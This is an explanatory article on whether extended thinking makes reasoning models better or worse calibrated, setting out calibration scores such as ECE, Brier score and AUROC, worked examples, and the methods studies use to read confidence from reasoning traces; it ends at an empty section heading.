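# Does Extended Thinking Improve or Degrade the Calibration of Reasoning Models?

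## What do calibration and extended thinking mean, and how is calibration measured?

Large language models produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Reasoning models, of which OpenAI's o1 was an early example, write a long reasoning trace before giving a final answer, a process often called extended thinking. Extended thinking improves accuracy on problems in mathematics, programming and science, sometimes by a lot, but its effect on the model's confidence is less settled. A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right, so that, for example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Good calibration helps people decide which answers to act on and which to check.

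*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that extended thinking makes stated confidence more accurate, while *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that deeper reasoning makes models more overconfident. These findings are hard to compare without knowing what each group counted as a reasoning model, how it controlled the thinking, and which calibration score it used.

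### Chat models and reasoning models

Both kinds begin as a base model, a network trained to predict the next token over a very large body of text. Developers turn it into a chat model by instruction tuning. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) published one such recipe in full in *Tülu 3*. They first fine-tuned the base model to imitate good responses to about 939,000 prompts, then trained it on pairs of responses in which one was marked as better. A chat model will write out a few steps if prompted to, but its training does not encourage long deliberation.

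Outcome-based reinforcement learning does. The model attempts a problem that has a checkable answer, and a program compares its final answer with the key. An attempt *y* at a question *x* then earns

$$R(x,y)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the final answer is correct}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Lambert and colleagues named this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. They gave a reward of 10 instead of 1 for a correct answer and subtracted a penalty when the model drifted far from its starting point. On school mathematics problems, their checker compared the last number in the response with the label. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, its average over many attempts equals the model's chance of getting the question right. The reward doesn't depend on the model's confidence, so a lucky guess receives as much as a sound derivation. Researchers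 disagree about how this affects the model's uncertainty.

The best-known application is DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The company first trained a version called R1-Zero directly from a base model, without instruction tuning (DeepSeek-AI, 2025, *DeepSeek-R1*). The model wrote 16 attempts at each question, and the algorithm made attempts that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. A second part of the reward covered format (the working had to appear between two marker tags). No part of the reward depended on length, but the traces still grew longer. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a hard American competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

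R1's developers trained it in several stages. They began with a few thousand conversational examples of reasoning, ran reinforcement learning, fine-tuned on a mixture of reasoning and other data, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning that also used learned models of human preference. A difference in calibration between R1 and an ordinary chat model therefore cannot be attributed to the binary reward alone.

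Reasoning distillation is a cheaper route. A strong reasoning model writes traces for many problems, and developers fine-tune a smaller model to reproduce them, without rewarding it for correct answers. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to replicate R1, describes the usual data as mathematics or coding problems with validated traces from R1. According to *Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), DeepSeek trained its own distilled models on 800,000 examples, of which 600,000 were long reasoning chains. Much less data can be enough. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter chat model on 1,000 questions with traces. With some control over its thinking time, the model beat OpenAI's o1-preview on competition mathematics.

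Developers often build one kind of model on top of another, which makes some comparisons fairly well controlled. Zeng and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a chat model from Alibaba, with R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a distilled model with the same architecture, and with Skywork-OR1-32B-Preview, which another group made by applying reinforcement learning to the distilled model. Each step changes both the training and the trace that the model writes before it answers, so a gain in calibration could come from either.

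Hybrid models make it possible to study the effect of the thinking trace separately from the effect of training. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of Alibaba models that were trained on long-trace examples and with outcome-based reinforcement learning, and only afterwards learned to answer with or without thinking. The software switches thinking off by putting an empty thinking block at the start of the response, so a comparison of the two modes holds the weights fixed and varies only the trace. However, the non-thinking mode, which studies use as the "chat model", runs on weights that reinforcement learning has already shaped. If that training had damaged calibration, the damage could be present in both modes and the comparison would not reveal it.

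Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, make a similar but broader complaint that two released models may differ in training signal, reasoning style and computing budget at once, and that a benchmark score does not show which of these mattered.

### Thinking budgets

Hariri and colleagues distinguish several ways to use more computation on a question, including lengthening one line of thought, sampling many complete answers and voting, and searching over partial solutions. Extended thinking is the first of these, and a thinking budget is the limit or effort level that controls how long it lasts. The budget sets an upper bound on computation, but a larger budget doesn't guarantee higher accuracy.

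Studies set thinking budgets in ways that are not interchangeable. The Qwen3 developers stop the trace at a length the user chooses and insert a sentence telling the model to answer from what it has so far. They report that they did not explicitly train the model for this. Commercial systems may offer only a few coarse settings, such as the low, medium and high levels that Mei and colleagues compared.

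Researchers can also cut a finished trace. *S1Arena-MM* (2026), a study of open models that handle images and video as well as text, sampled one trace of up to 2,048 tokens per question without telling the model about any budget. It then cut that trace at 0, 128, 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 tokens, closed it with the marker that ends thinking, and read the probabilities of the answer options at each point. For several models, including Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma 4, accuracy on images and video was 2.0 to 6.4 points lower with an empty trace in thinking mode than with thinking switched off. A curve of accuracy or calibration against budget may therefore start at a worse level than the same model reaches with thinking switched off, and part of the early improvement may only make up for that loss.

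Budgets can also lengthen a trace. Muennighoff and colleagues appended the word "Wait" whenever their model would have stopped, which raised its accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 50% to 57%. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) uses two variants, one that appends "Wait" a set number of times and one that keeps appending it until the trace reaches an exact token count. Both variants make a model continue past the point where it would have answered, while truncation makes it answer earlier. Lengthening and truncation both differ somewhat from letting a model think for as long as it likes, since its traces may then be long simply because the questions are hard.

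### Calibration, overconfidence and discrimination

Confidence here means a number between 0 and 1 attached to an answer, whether the model writes it, or a researcher computes it from token probabilities or from agreement among repeated samples. Mei and colleagues give the usual formal definition of perfect calibration. If *Ŷ* is the model's answer, *Y* the true one and *P̂* the confidence, then for every value *p*

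$$\Pr(\hat Y = Y \mid \hat P = p) = p .$$

Calibration is a property of a collection of answers, because a single answer given at 70% confidence is either right or wrong, and neither result shows that 70% was the wrong number.

A model is overconfident where its confidence exceeds its accuracy, and underconfident where its confidence is lower than its accuracy. The same model can be both, at different levels of confidence. Researchers often show this with a reliability diagram, which plots accuracy against confidence. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence.

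Discrimination, which is separate from calibration, is the extent to which a model gives right answers higher confidence than wrong ones, whatever the absolute level. Zeng and colleagues call the corresponding task failure prediction. A model can be well calibrated without discriminating well, and vice versa. If a model answers 60% of questions correctly and gives every answer 60% confidence, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for finding the errors. If it instead gives 99% confidence to every right answer and 98% to every wrong one, its confidence separates the two groups perfectly, but it is very overconfident.

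### Three scores and three imaginary models

Expected calibration error, or ECE, sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighted by the number of answers there:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here *n* is the number of answers, |*B*ₘ| is the number in bin *m*, and acc and conf are the accuracy and average confidence within the bin. Zeng and colleagues use ten bins. Because ECE can be noisy and can change with the choice of bins, they also report adaptive calibration error, a variant in which every bin holds the same number of answers. Noise is a significant concern for reasoning models because the hardest tests are short. The 2024 and 2025 AIME contain 60 problems in total, an average of six per bin. Zeng and colleagues ran the set five times, but this added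 only more answers to the same problems. Mei and colleagues also use maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any one bin.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence *c*ᵢ and the outcome *y*ᵢ, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\mathrm{Brier}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i-y_i)^2$$

Lower is better. It is a proper scoring rule, a score whose expected value is best when the stated probability is the true one. The proof takes one line. If an answer is right with probability *p* and the model states *c*, the expected score is

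$$p(1-c)^2+(1-p)c^2=(c-p)^2+p(1-p),$$

which is smallest at *c* = *p*. The first term on the right is the penalty for stating the wrong number. The second depends only on how uncertain the answer really was.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half by convention. With *n*₊ right answers and *n*₋ wrong ones,

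$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\frac{1}{n_+n_-}\sum_{i\,\text{right}}\;\sum_{j\,\text{wrong}}\Bigl(\mathbf 1[c_i>c_j]+\tfrac12\,\mathbf 1[c_i=c_j]\Bigr).$$

A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

Three imaginary models, each answering 100 questions, show how far these scores can diverge. Model A gives 90% confidence every time and gets 60 right. Model B gives 95% every time and gets 80 right. Model C gives 80% on 60 questions and gets 48 of them right, and gives 30% on the other 40 and gets 12 right.

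| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.75 |

All of A's answers fall in one bin, so its ECE is 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30. Its Brier score is 0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.9² = 0.33. Its AUROC is 0.50 because every pair of a right and a wrong answer is tied. The same steps give B's row. C has no gap in either of its bins, so its ECE is 0. Its 60 right and 40 wrong answers form 2,400 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 1,344 of them, and 912 are ties, which count as half, so its AUROC is (1,344 + 456) / 2,400 = 0.75.

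B's ECE is half of A's only because its accuracy is higher, and so closer to a confidence level that was already near the maximum in A. B's confidence is no better at identifying wrong answers. B is also worse on the questions it gets wrong, since it gives each wrong answer 95% confidence, compared with A's 90%. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) warns that in reinforcement learning, ECE may fall simply because accuracy improves. Extended thinking also usually raises accuracy, so the same caution applies.

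The fall is not automatic, though, because confidence can rise faster than accuracy. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), an influential study that predates chat models, found that newer networks were worse calibrated even though they made fewer errors.

The Brier score captures part of the problem. By the identity above, A's 0.33 splits into a penalty of 0.09 for misstated confidence and 0.24 of uncertainty, and B's 0.1825 splits into 0.0225 and 0.16. C has no penalty and 0.18 of uncertainty. B and C therefore score almost the same for different reasons, B because it is right more often and C because its confidence is well calibrated and informative. Yoon and colleagues favour reporting all three scores because ECE ignores discrimination, AUROC ignores the absolute level of confidence, and the Brier score reflects both. The Brier score also depends on accuracy, so two models'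 scores are easiest to interpret when their accuracy is similar.

C's higher AUROC is useful because a user can discard the 40 answers at 30% confidence and keep 60 that are 80% right, which matches B's accuracy even though C is a weaker model. No confidence threshold would raise accuracy this way for A or B. Miscalibration, by contrast, is sometimes easy to correct without changing the model. Anyone who knows A's track record can read its 90% as 60%, which brings ECE to zero and leaves AUROC at 0.50. The 2017 study recommended a similar correction called temperature scaling, which rescales a network's outputs by a single constant fitted to data with known answers.

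Real models can resemble A and B. Yoon and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct put more than 80% of its answers to a set of trivia questions in two confidence bins, centred on 85% and 95%. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that confidence also crowds onto a few values in models whose reinforcement learning included a reward for good confidence.

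### What accuracy and ECE imply about confidence

Many papers report accuracy and ECE but leave out the average confidence, which is the figure that would reveal a model like B. The two published numbers put a limit on it. Write *c̄* for mean confidence and *a* for accuracy. Both are weighted averages over the bins, so

$$\bar c-a=\sum_{m}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\bigl(\mathrm{conf}(B_m)-\mathrm{acc}(B_m)\bigr)\;\le\;\sum_{m}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\bigl|\mathrm{conf}(B_m)-\mathrm{acc}(B_m)\bigr|=\mathrm{ECE},$$

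because a sum can never exceed the sum of its absolute values. Hence

$$\bar c\le a+\mathrm{ECE}.$$

Mean confidence equals accuracy plus ECE when no bin is underconfident, as in A (0.60 + 0.30 = 0.90) and B (0.80 + 0.15 = 0.95). The same argument with the signs reversed shows that mean confidence is at least accuracy minus ECE. If a paper reports 50% accuracy and an ECE of 0.20, mean confidence must therefore be between 30% and 70%, and it is 70% if the model is overconfident in every bin.

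Accuracy and ECE in the formula must cover the same answers. On factual benchmarks, Zeng and colleagues compute calibration only over the questions a model attempted, so accuracy must be computed over those questions too. The bound is loose when overconfident and underconfident bins offset each other. For example, if a model gives 90% confidence on 50 questions and 40% on another 50, and gets 30 right in each half, its ECE is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.25 and its accuracy is 0.60. The bound then allows a mean confidence of up to 0.85, but the actual mean is 0.65.

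Ma and colleagues deal with that kind of mixture through positive calibration error, or PCE, which has the formula of ECE but counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy:

$$\mathrm{PCE}=\sum_{m:\,\mathrm{conf}(B_m)>\mathrm{acc}(B_m)}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

In the last example PCE is 0.15, all of it from the 90% bin. PCE also gives a tighter limit on mean confidence, which can be no higher than accuracy plus PCE, here 0.75.

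PCE separates overconfidence from underconfidence, but accuracy still affects it. A and B have no underconfident bins, so their PCE equals their ECE and also falls from 0.30 to 0.15. A drop in PCE, like a drop in ECE, may therefore reflect higher accuracy. A rise in PCE is more informative, because if a model is overconfident in every bin and both its accuracy and its PCE rise, its mean confidence must have risen by the sum of the two increases.

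## How is a single confidence number taken from a long reasoning trace?

ECE, the Brier score and AUROC all need one confidence number for every answer, but a reasoning model produces text, a trace that can run to thousands of tokens followed by an answer that may be a single token. Researchers get a number by asking the model how confident it is, reading the probabilities it gave to the answer tokens or to the whole trace, sampling many answers and counting how many agree, or having a model read the trace again and judge it. These methods can give very different numbers for the same answer, so a study's conclusion about extended thinking can depend on which one it used.

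One reason they differ is that they estimate different probabilities. Let *x* be the question, *r* the trace and *a* the answer. The chance that the model ends up with *a* is an average over all the traces it could write:

$$P(a\mid x)=\sum_{r}P(r\mid x)\,P(a\mid x,r).$$

Suppose 60% of a model's traces on a problem reach 42 and 40% reach 36, and the model copies the result into its final answer with probability 0.99. The probability of the answer tokens given the problem and the trace, *P*(*a* | *x*, *r*), is 0.99 for either result, while the share of samples that answer 42 is about 0.6. Neither number is necessarily the probability that 42 is correct.

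### Verbalized confidence

The simplest method is to ask the model for its confidence, which it gives as a phrase such as "Highly likely" or a number such as 0.95, as Yoon and colleagues describe. Mei and colleagues tried four prompts. The basic prompt asks for an answer and a confidence between 0 and 100. The second asks the model to analyse the question step by step first, the third asks for a confidence at every step, and the fourth asks for the model's five best guesses with a confidence for each. On average, the choice of prompt made little difference to the calibration or accuracy of the four reasoning models they tested, probably because such models work step by step without being told to.

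The scale can be fine or coarse. *ConfTuner* (2025), which describes a way of training models to state their confidence, uses the words "Confidence: " followed by a whole number, either from 0 to 100 or from 0 to 9. A researcher with access to the model's token probabilities can also look at the alternatives to the number it wrote. If *f*ᵢ is the model's raw score for the number *i*, then

$$q_i=\frac{\exp(f_i)}{\sum_{j=0}^{N}\exp(f_j)}$$

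is the probability of that number among the permitted ones. This shows, for instance, whether the model chose 80 by a wide margin or almost wrote 60.

Verbalized confidence uses only a few extra tokens and requires no access to the model's internals, so Mei and colleagues used it for commercial systems. Its best-known weakness is that the numbers cluster near the top of the scale. In their experiments, the stated confidence was often above 85% even when the answer was wrong.

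Confidence numbers can also be unstable. In *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a reward for good calibration. Its responses gave different confidences for the same answer, and even for one fixed answer, several confidence values had substantial probability. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025), which introduced that reward, reported more stable confidences from a model built on Qwen2.5-7B. When the model repeatedly assessed a fixed solution, most of the confidences varied little. The tests are only partly comparable, because Yu and colleagues also compared separate responses, whose working may differ. The Qwen-based model was still inconsistent between answers, since on datasets unlike the training data, its confidences in mutually exclusive answers from different samples added up to more than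 1.

### The probability of the answer tokens

A language model assigns a probability to each token it writes, so researchers can read a confidence from the final answer without asking the model to state one. Multiple-choice questions are the easiest case. *Instinct vs. Reflection* (2026) describes a procedure for models that handle images as well as text. Each option has a single-token label such as A or B, and the prompt ends with a fixed phrase such as "Final answer:". The researcher reads the log-probability of each label as the next token and rescales the values so that they sum to 1. The rescaled value of the chosen label is the confidence.

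Longer answers require some way of combining token probabilities. Multiplying them gives the probability of the whole answer but penalises long answers, so four tokens at 0.9 each give 0.66. Averaging them, as Damani and colleagues do, gives 0.9 in the same example. Both methods add almost no computation, but they need the token probabilities, and Mei and colleagues note that the leading closed reasoning models generally don't provide them.

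The larger problem is that after a long trace, the answer-token probability tends to be close to 1 for nearly every answer. If the trace ends with "so the total is 42", almost any competent model will give 42 a very high probability as the answer. The probability then measures whether the answer follows from the trace, so it can be just as high when the trace and answer are wrong.

The answer is often settled well before the trace ends. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) measures the probability of the eventual answer at each step of a trace, scaled so that 0 is its level with no trace and 1 its level after the full trace. For gpt-oss-20b on mathematics problems, most values were near 0 or near 1, and in most traces a single sentence moved the value from one to the other. This model reached its final answer after 43–68% of the trace, depending on the dataset, and Google's gemma-4-26B-A4B-it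 often did so after 13–23%. *TERMINATOR* (2026) found that, averaged over many traces, confidence in the next token spikes where the final answer first appears. A confidence reading taken at the end of the trace may therefore come hundreds of tokens after the part where the model was uncertain.

Damani and colleagues include answer-token probability as a baseline, and their results show both its saturation and the information it still carries. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with the usual binary reward on a modified version of HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They had removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions. The trained model answered 63.0% of the questions correctly.

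| Confidence read from the same model | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Answer-token probability | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.72 |

A model that wrote 100% after every answer would get exactly the scores in the first row, because its error rate is 37% and every right answer would tie with every wrong one. The answer-token probabilities are nearly as overconfident, but their AUROC is well above chance, so small differences near 100% still help separate right answers from wrong ones. For example, a wrong answer might get 0.98 and a right one 0.999. Judged by ECE alone, the two methods would have looked about equally bad.

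This advantage did not hold everywhere. Answer-token probability had an AUROC of only 0.52 on mathematics benchmarks for a model trained on mathematics. The HotpotQA model averaged 0.60 on six other datasets.

### What makes the answer tokens so certain?

Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) call this effect of the trace on the answer tokens "implicit answer conditioning" in *The Cost of Reasoning*. They tested vision-language models, which answer questions about images, so their results may not carry over fully to text-only reasoning models. In one example, a model gave a length as 3 inches when the right answer was 2. Its confidence in 3 rose sharply as the trace settled on that value, and ended higher than when the model answered without a trace.

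The experiments covered four instruction-tuned models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, each answering directly and then again with a prompt to reason first. They also compared one of these, Qwen3-VL-8B, with its reasoning-trained counterpart, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. The four benchmarks were OK-VQA (questions about pictures that require outside knowledge), MathVista (visual mathematics), MMMU-Pro-Vision (expert-level problems) and Oxford-IIIT Pet (identifying breeds of cat and dog). The main metric, the prediction rejection ratio (PRR), measures discrimination. It is based on how much the error rate falls as a user discards the least confident answers, compared with the fall under a perfect ranking. A score of 1 matches the perfect ranking, and 0 is no better than discarding at random.

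On MathVista, the reasoning-trained model was much more accurate than the chat model (80.3% versus 63.6%), but its answer probabilities were almost useless for finding its mistakes, with a PRR of 0.011 versus 0.432 for the chat model.

Trace length does not seem to explain this. Among the prompted models, longer traces went with lower confidence, even after Welch and colleagues controlled for whether the answer was right. Confidence was higher when the final answer appeared more often in the trace, including among wrong answers.

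To test the link directly, they took 3,900 OK-VQA questions where the predicted answer appeared in the trace, masked every occurrence, and recomputed the probability of the same answer. Accuracy could not change, because the answer stayed the same. The PRR rose from 0.141 to 0.475, close to the model's 0.498 without a trace. Masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210.

This is good evidence that mentions of the answer cause much of the damage, at least where traces are short. The same model's traces on OK-VQA averaged about 49 tokens, far fewer than a reasoning model writes on a hard problem. On MathVista, masking random tokens also did a lot of harm, probably because it removed parts of the working, so the test is harder to interpret there.

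Welch and colleagues also stress that confidence rises by about the same amount for right and wrong answers. The ranking of answers by confidence gets worse because the rise varies between individual answers for reasons unrelated to correctness, such as how often the trace repeats the answer, and because scores near 1 have little room to differ. If every score rose by the same amount, the ranking would not change.

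### The probability of the whole trace

If the answer tokens come too late, the tokens before them can be scored instead. Multiplying all their probabilities together works poorly because the product shrinks as the trace gets longer, even if the answer is the same. A 5,000-token trace with an average token probability of 0.95 would have a probability of around 10⁻¹¹¹. Methods that use the whole trace therefore average over tokens in some way.

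A recent example is DeepConf, which *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) sets out in detail. At each position *t* it takes the *k* most likely next tokens, with probabilities *p*⁽¹⁾ to *p*⁽ᵏ⁾, and computes

$$c_t=-\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log p_t^{(j)}.$$

DeepConf scores each token by the negative mean log-probability of the top *k* candidates. A high score means the model was sure of the next token, because when one candidate has nearly all the probability, the others have very negative log-probabilities. With *k* = 2, probabilities of 0.999 and 0.001 give a score of about 3.5, while 0.5 and 0.5 give about 0.7. DeepConf then averages these scores over a sliding window of tokens and takes the lowest window average as the confidence of the whole trace. A single uncertain passage can therefore give a trace a low score, even if its last lines are certain.

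This needs no extra samples, but the software has to save token probabilities during generation. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) points out that saving all of them is impractical. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 4,000-token trace produces 400 million probabilities. Keeping only the top 20 candidates at each position, as *TERMINATOR* does for the same measure, reduces this to 80,000.

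The token score is not a probability, so Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, divide it by 8 and cap it at 1 to get a number between 0 and 1. They acknowledge that this can compress differences at the top of the scale. An ECE computed from this number depends partly on the choice of 8, whereas AUROC mostly does not.

The score may also depend on trace length, a concern raised in the title of *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*. A longer trace contains more windows, so the minimum across them tends to be lower even if the model is no less sure on average. Longer traces also tend to come from harder questions, so a low score could predict errors only because it reflects length.

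### Sampling agreement and semantic entropy

Another approach is to run the model several times and see whether it reaches the same answer. If *a*⁽ᵏ⁾ is the answer from sample *k* and *A*\* the most common answer, then

$$\text{agreement}=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf 1\bigl[a^{(k)}=A^{*}\bigr].$$

This method estimates *P*(*a* | *x*), the answer's probability averaged over traces, whereas the answer-token probability is conditioned on a single trace. It requires only black-box access to the model.

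Open-ended answers need an extra step, because "Paris" and "the French capital" are the same answer in different words. Semantic entropy deals with this by grouping samples by meaning. In the version Yu and colleagues use, a judge goes through the sampled responses in order and puts each into the first group whose first member means the same thing, or starts a new group. If *P̂*ₘ is the share of samples in group *m*, then

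$$\mathrm{SE}=-\sum_{m}\hat P_m\log\hat P_m,\qquad \hat s=e^{-\mathrm{SE}},$$

and *ŝ* serves as the confidence. If ten samples fall into groups of six, three and one, SE is 0.90 and *ŝ* is 0.41, while simple agreement is 0.60. The two coincide when all the samples agree or when they split evenly. In between, semantic entropy also takes account of how the minority answers are spread. The same ten samples can therefore give a different ECE under each method. Semantic entropy also belongs to the question and not to any one answer, so an answer from the group of one gets the same 0.41 as an answer from the group of six.

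Welch and colleagues drew ten samples per question and found that sampling agreement generally held up better than answer-token probability. The table gives the PRR of both measures for the chat and reasoning-trained versions of Qwen3-VL-8B, in that order.

| Benchmark | Accuracy | PRR, answer-token probability | PRR, sampling agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OK-VQA | 55.9% → 56.0% | 0.525 → 0.110 | 0.436 → 0.502 |
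| MathVista | 63.6% → 80.3% | 0.432 → 0.011 | 0.345 → 0.767 |
| MMMU-Pro-Vision | 38.1% → 56.6% | 0.450 → 0.357 | 0.107 → 0.455 |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 79.3% → 77.2% | 0.710 → 0.120 | 0.525 → 0.223 |

Answer-token probability ranked the answers better than agreement did on all four benchmarks when there was no reasoning trace, but agreement ranked them better on all four when there was one. Agreement's ranking still got much worse with a trace on the pet photographs, where reasoning did not improve accuracy, so Welch and colleagues' description of agreement as robust to reasoning is a little too strong.

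The benefit comes more from comparing the answers than from drawing extra samples. Welch and colleagues also averaged the answer probabilities over the ten samples without checking whether the answers matched. The PRR of that score fell from 0.440 to 0.036 on MathVista, but on MMMU-Pro-Vision it rose and did better than agreement.

They also report that prompting for reasoning lowered the ECE of sampling agreement in all 16 combinations of instruction-tuned model and benchmark, and raised the ECE of answer-token probability in 13 of them. With InternVL3-9B on MathVista, for example, the ECE of agreement fell from 0.179 to 0.125, while that of answer-token probability rose from 0.047 to 0.200. Higher accuracy can't fully explain the drop in the ECE of agreement, because it also fell on OK-VQA, where reasoning made all four models less accurate.

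The main drawback is the computation needed to write *K* full traces. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking averaged about 1,400 reasoning tokens on MathVista, so ten samples take about 14,000 tokens to score an answer one or two tokens long. Khanmohammadi and colleagues consider this prohibitive for long traces. Welch and colleagues are less concerned because the samples can run in parallel and the quality of the score declines gradually with fewer of them. With ten samples, the score can change only in steps of 0.1. It also depends on how much randomness the sampling allows, since with none every sample would be the same.

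Agreement also fails as a measure of confidence when a model makes the same mistake every time, because ten identical wrong answers get the same agreement score as ten identical right ones. Yu and colleagues argue that training with a binary reward does nothing to prevent this, since every wrong answer gets zero whether or not the wrong answers agree.

### A second pass over the trace

The remaining methods have a model, or a smaller trained classifier, read the finished output. The one that takes the least compute shows the model its answer, asks whether it is correct, and divides the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". Welch and colleagues got mixed results from this. For Qwen3-VL-8B on MathVista, the PRR rose from 0.473 to 0.557 when they prompted the chat model to reason, but it was only 0.291 for the reasoning-trained model.

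Mei and colleagues tried a fuller version that they call introspective uncertainty quantification. A model first answers a question and states its confidence. A fresh instance of the same model, with no memory of the first session, then receives the trace and states its own confidence in that answer. It may not change the answer, because the researchers wanted it to concentrate on the reasoning and not solve the problem again. They compared three prompts for this second stage:

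- IUQ-Low neutrally asks the model to reason about its uncertainty, given the trace and the earlier confidence.
- IUQ-Medium asks it to find flaws in the trace and in the earlier confidence.
- IUQ-High also asks for flaws, but leaves out the earlier confidence.

They tested these prompts on GPQA (graduate-level science questions), StrategyQA (questions with implicit reasoning steps) and SimpleQA (short factual questions). The neutral prompt slightly raised average ECE and moved more answers above 85% confidence. The two critical prompts lowered ECE on every dataset, most of all on SimpleQA, except that IUQ-High did not lower it on StrategyQA.

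Introspection affected models differently, which the averages don't show. It improved the calibration of o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, whose answers moved from the high-confidence bins to lower ones. It worsened the calibration of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had been the best calibrated of the models. Claude's confidence rose, and the share of its answers with 90% to 95% confidence nearly doubled. Mei and colleagues suggest that details of Claude's implementation may be responsible, but they could not check because the model is closed.

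It is also unclear how much the second reader learned from the trace. Asking a model to find flaws will tend to lower its confidence, and for an overconfident model that reduces ECE even if the flaws are no more common in wrong answers than in right ones. Mei and colleagues measured ECE and maximum calibration error, and neither can distinguish a general fall in confidence from a better ability to spot mistakes. An AUROC for each stage could distinguish them. Claude's result does show that a critical prompt doesn't lower confidence in every model. The method also requires a second round of reasoning and a trace that the second instance can read, which is why Mei and colleagues left out Google's Gemini.

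Khanmohammadi and colleagues evaluated trained estimators on a larger scale, using 347,496 traces from six open reasoning models. They marked each answer right or wrong and trained small networks to predict correctness from the text of the trace or from the model's hidden states (its internal activations). The training data covered 10,000 questions, and the test questions came from different datasets in medicine, law, finance, mathematics and general reasoning. The best AUROC was 0.672, from a classifier that used the text, which is modest for a method that needs thousands of labelled answers. The best ECE was 0.148, from a different type of estimator that modelled the structure of the trace. More complex networks did not reliably outperform simpler ones.

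### Do the hedges in a trace match measured uncertainty?

A person or another model may judge how confident a trace is from its wording. Yoon and colleagues note that reasoning models often write phrases such as "I think" and "maybe", which chat models rarely do. Gani and colleagues tested whether this language matches the model's internal confidence, using seven models and five datasets. They had another model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, rate how decisive each step of a trace sounded from 0 to 1, after checking its ratings against human ones. They scored the match between each rating *D* and a measure of internal confidence *C* for the same step as 1 − |*D* − *C*|.

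They used three versions of *C*. The first was the DeepConf token score. The second was a running average built from hidden states and token probabilities, in which doubt early in the trace still lowers later values. The third measured sampling agreement for single steps. The model continued the trace ten times from the same point, and a judge counted how many continuations were consistent with the original step. They limited this to 20 steps per trace, which still allows up to 40,000 extra tokens.

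The wording of the traces matched the models' internal confidence moderately well, though the match depended on how confidence was measured. For the two models reported most fully, average scores ran from about 0.66 to 0.78, so wording and internal confidence typically differed by 0.2 to 0.35. Across traces, decisiveness had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the DeepConf score but only 0.10 with sampling agreement. Gani and colleagues think the correlation with DeepConf is higher because DeepConf follows the local wording of the trace. The next token is therefore harder to predict in a hedged trace, but another attempt would not necessarily come out differently.

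In two controlled comparisons, learning to write long traces weakened the match between a model's decisiveness and its internal confidence. Gani and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with versions fine-tuned on traces from DeepSeek-R1, a method called reasoning distillation. On graduate-level science questions, the Qwen model's decisiveness fell from 0.96 to 0.58 after distillation, while its confidence on the hidden-state measure barely moved, from 0.91 to 0.93. The match between them fell from 0.88 to 0.64. Llama showed the same pattern. The distilled models wrote more hesitation and self-correction without a corresponding fall in internal confidence.

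Distillation does not always have this effect. Gani and colleagues compared Qwen3-8B, already a reasoning model, with a version distilled from R1. The distilled version sounded more decisive but had lower token-level confidence, and the match on a set of very hard expert questions was 0.79, compared with 0.55 for the original.

A close match between a model's hedges and its internal confidence would not make the hedges a good guide to correctness, because the internal measures can be wrong too. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, had almost the same average decisiveness on those expert questions (0.55) as on a set of multi-step reasoning puzzles (0.54), but it got 11% of the expert questions right and 65% of the puzzles. Instructions that had made chat models' wording more faithful in earlier work raised the reasoning models' accuracy but barely changed the match between their words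 and their internal confidence.

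## Are reasoning models better calibrated than chat models on reasoning problems?

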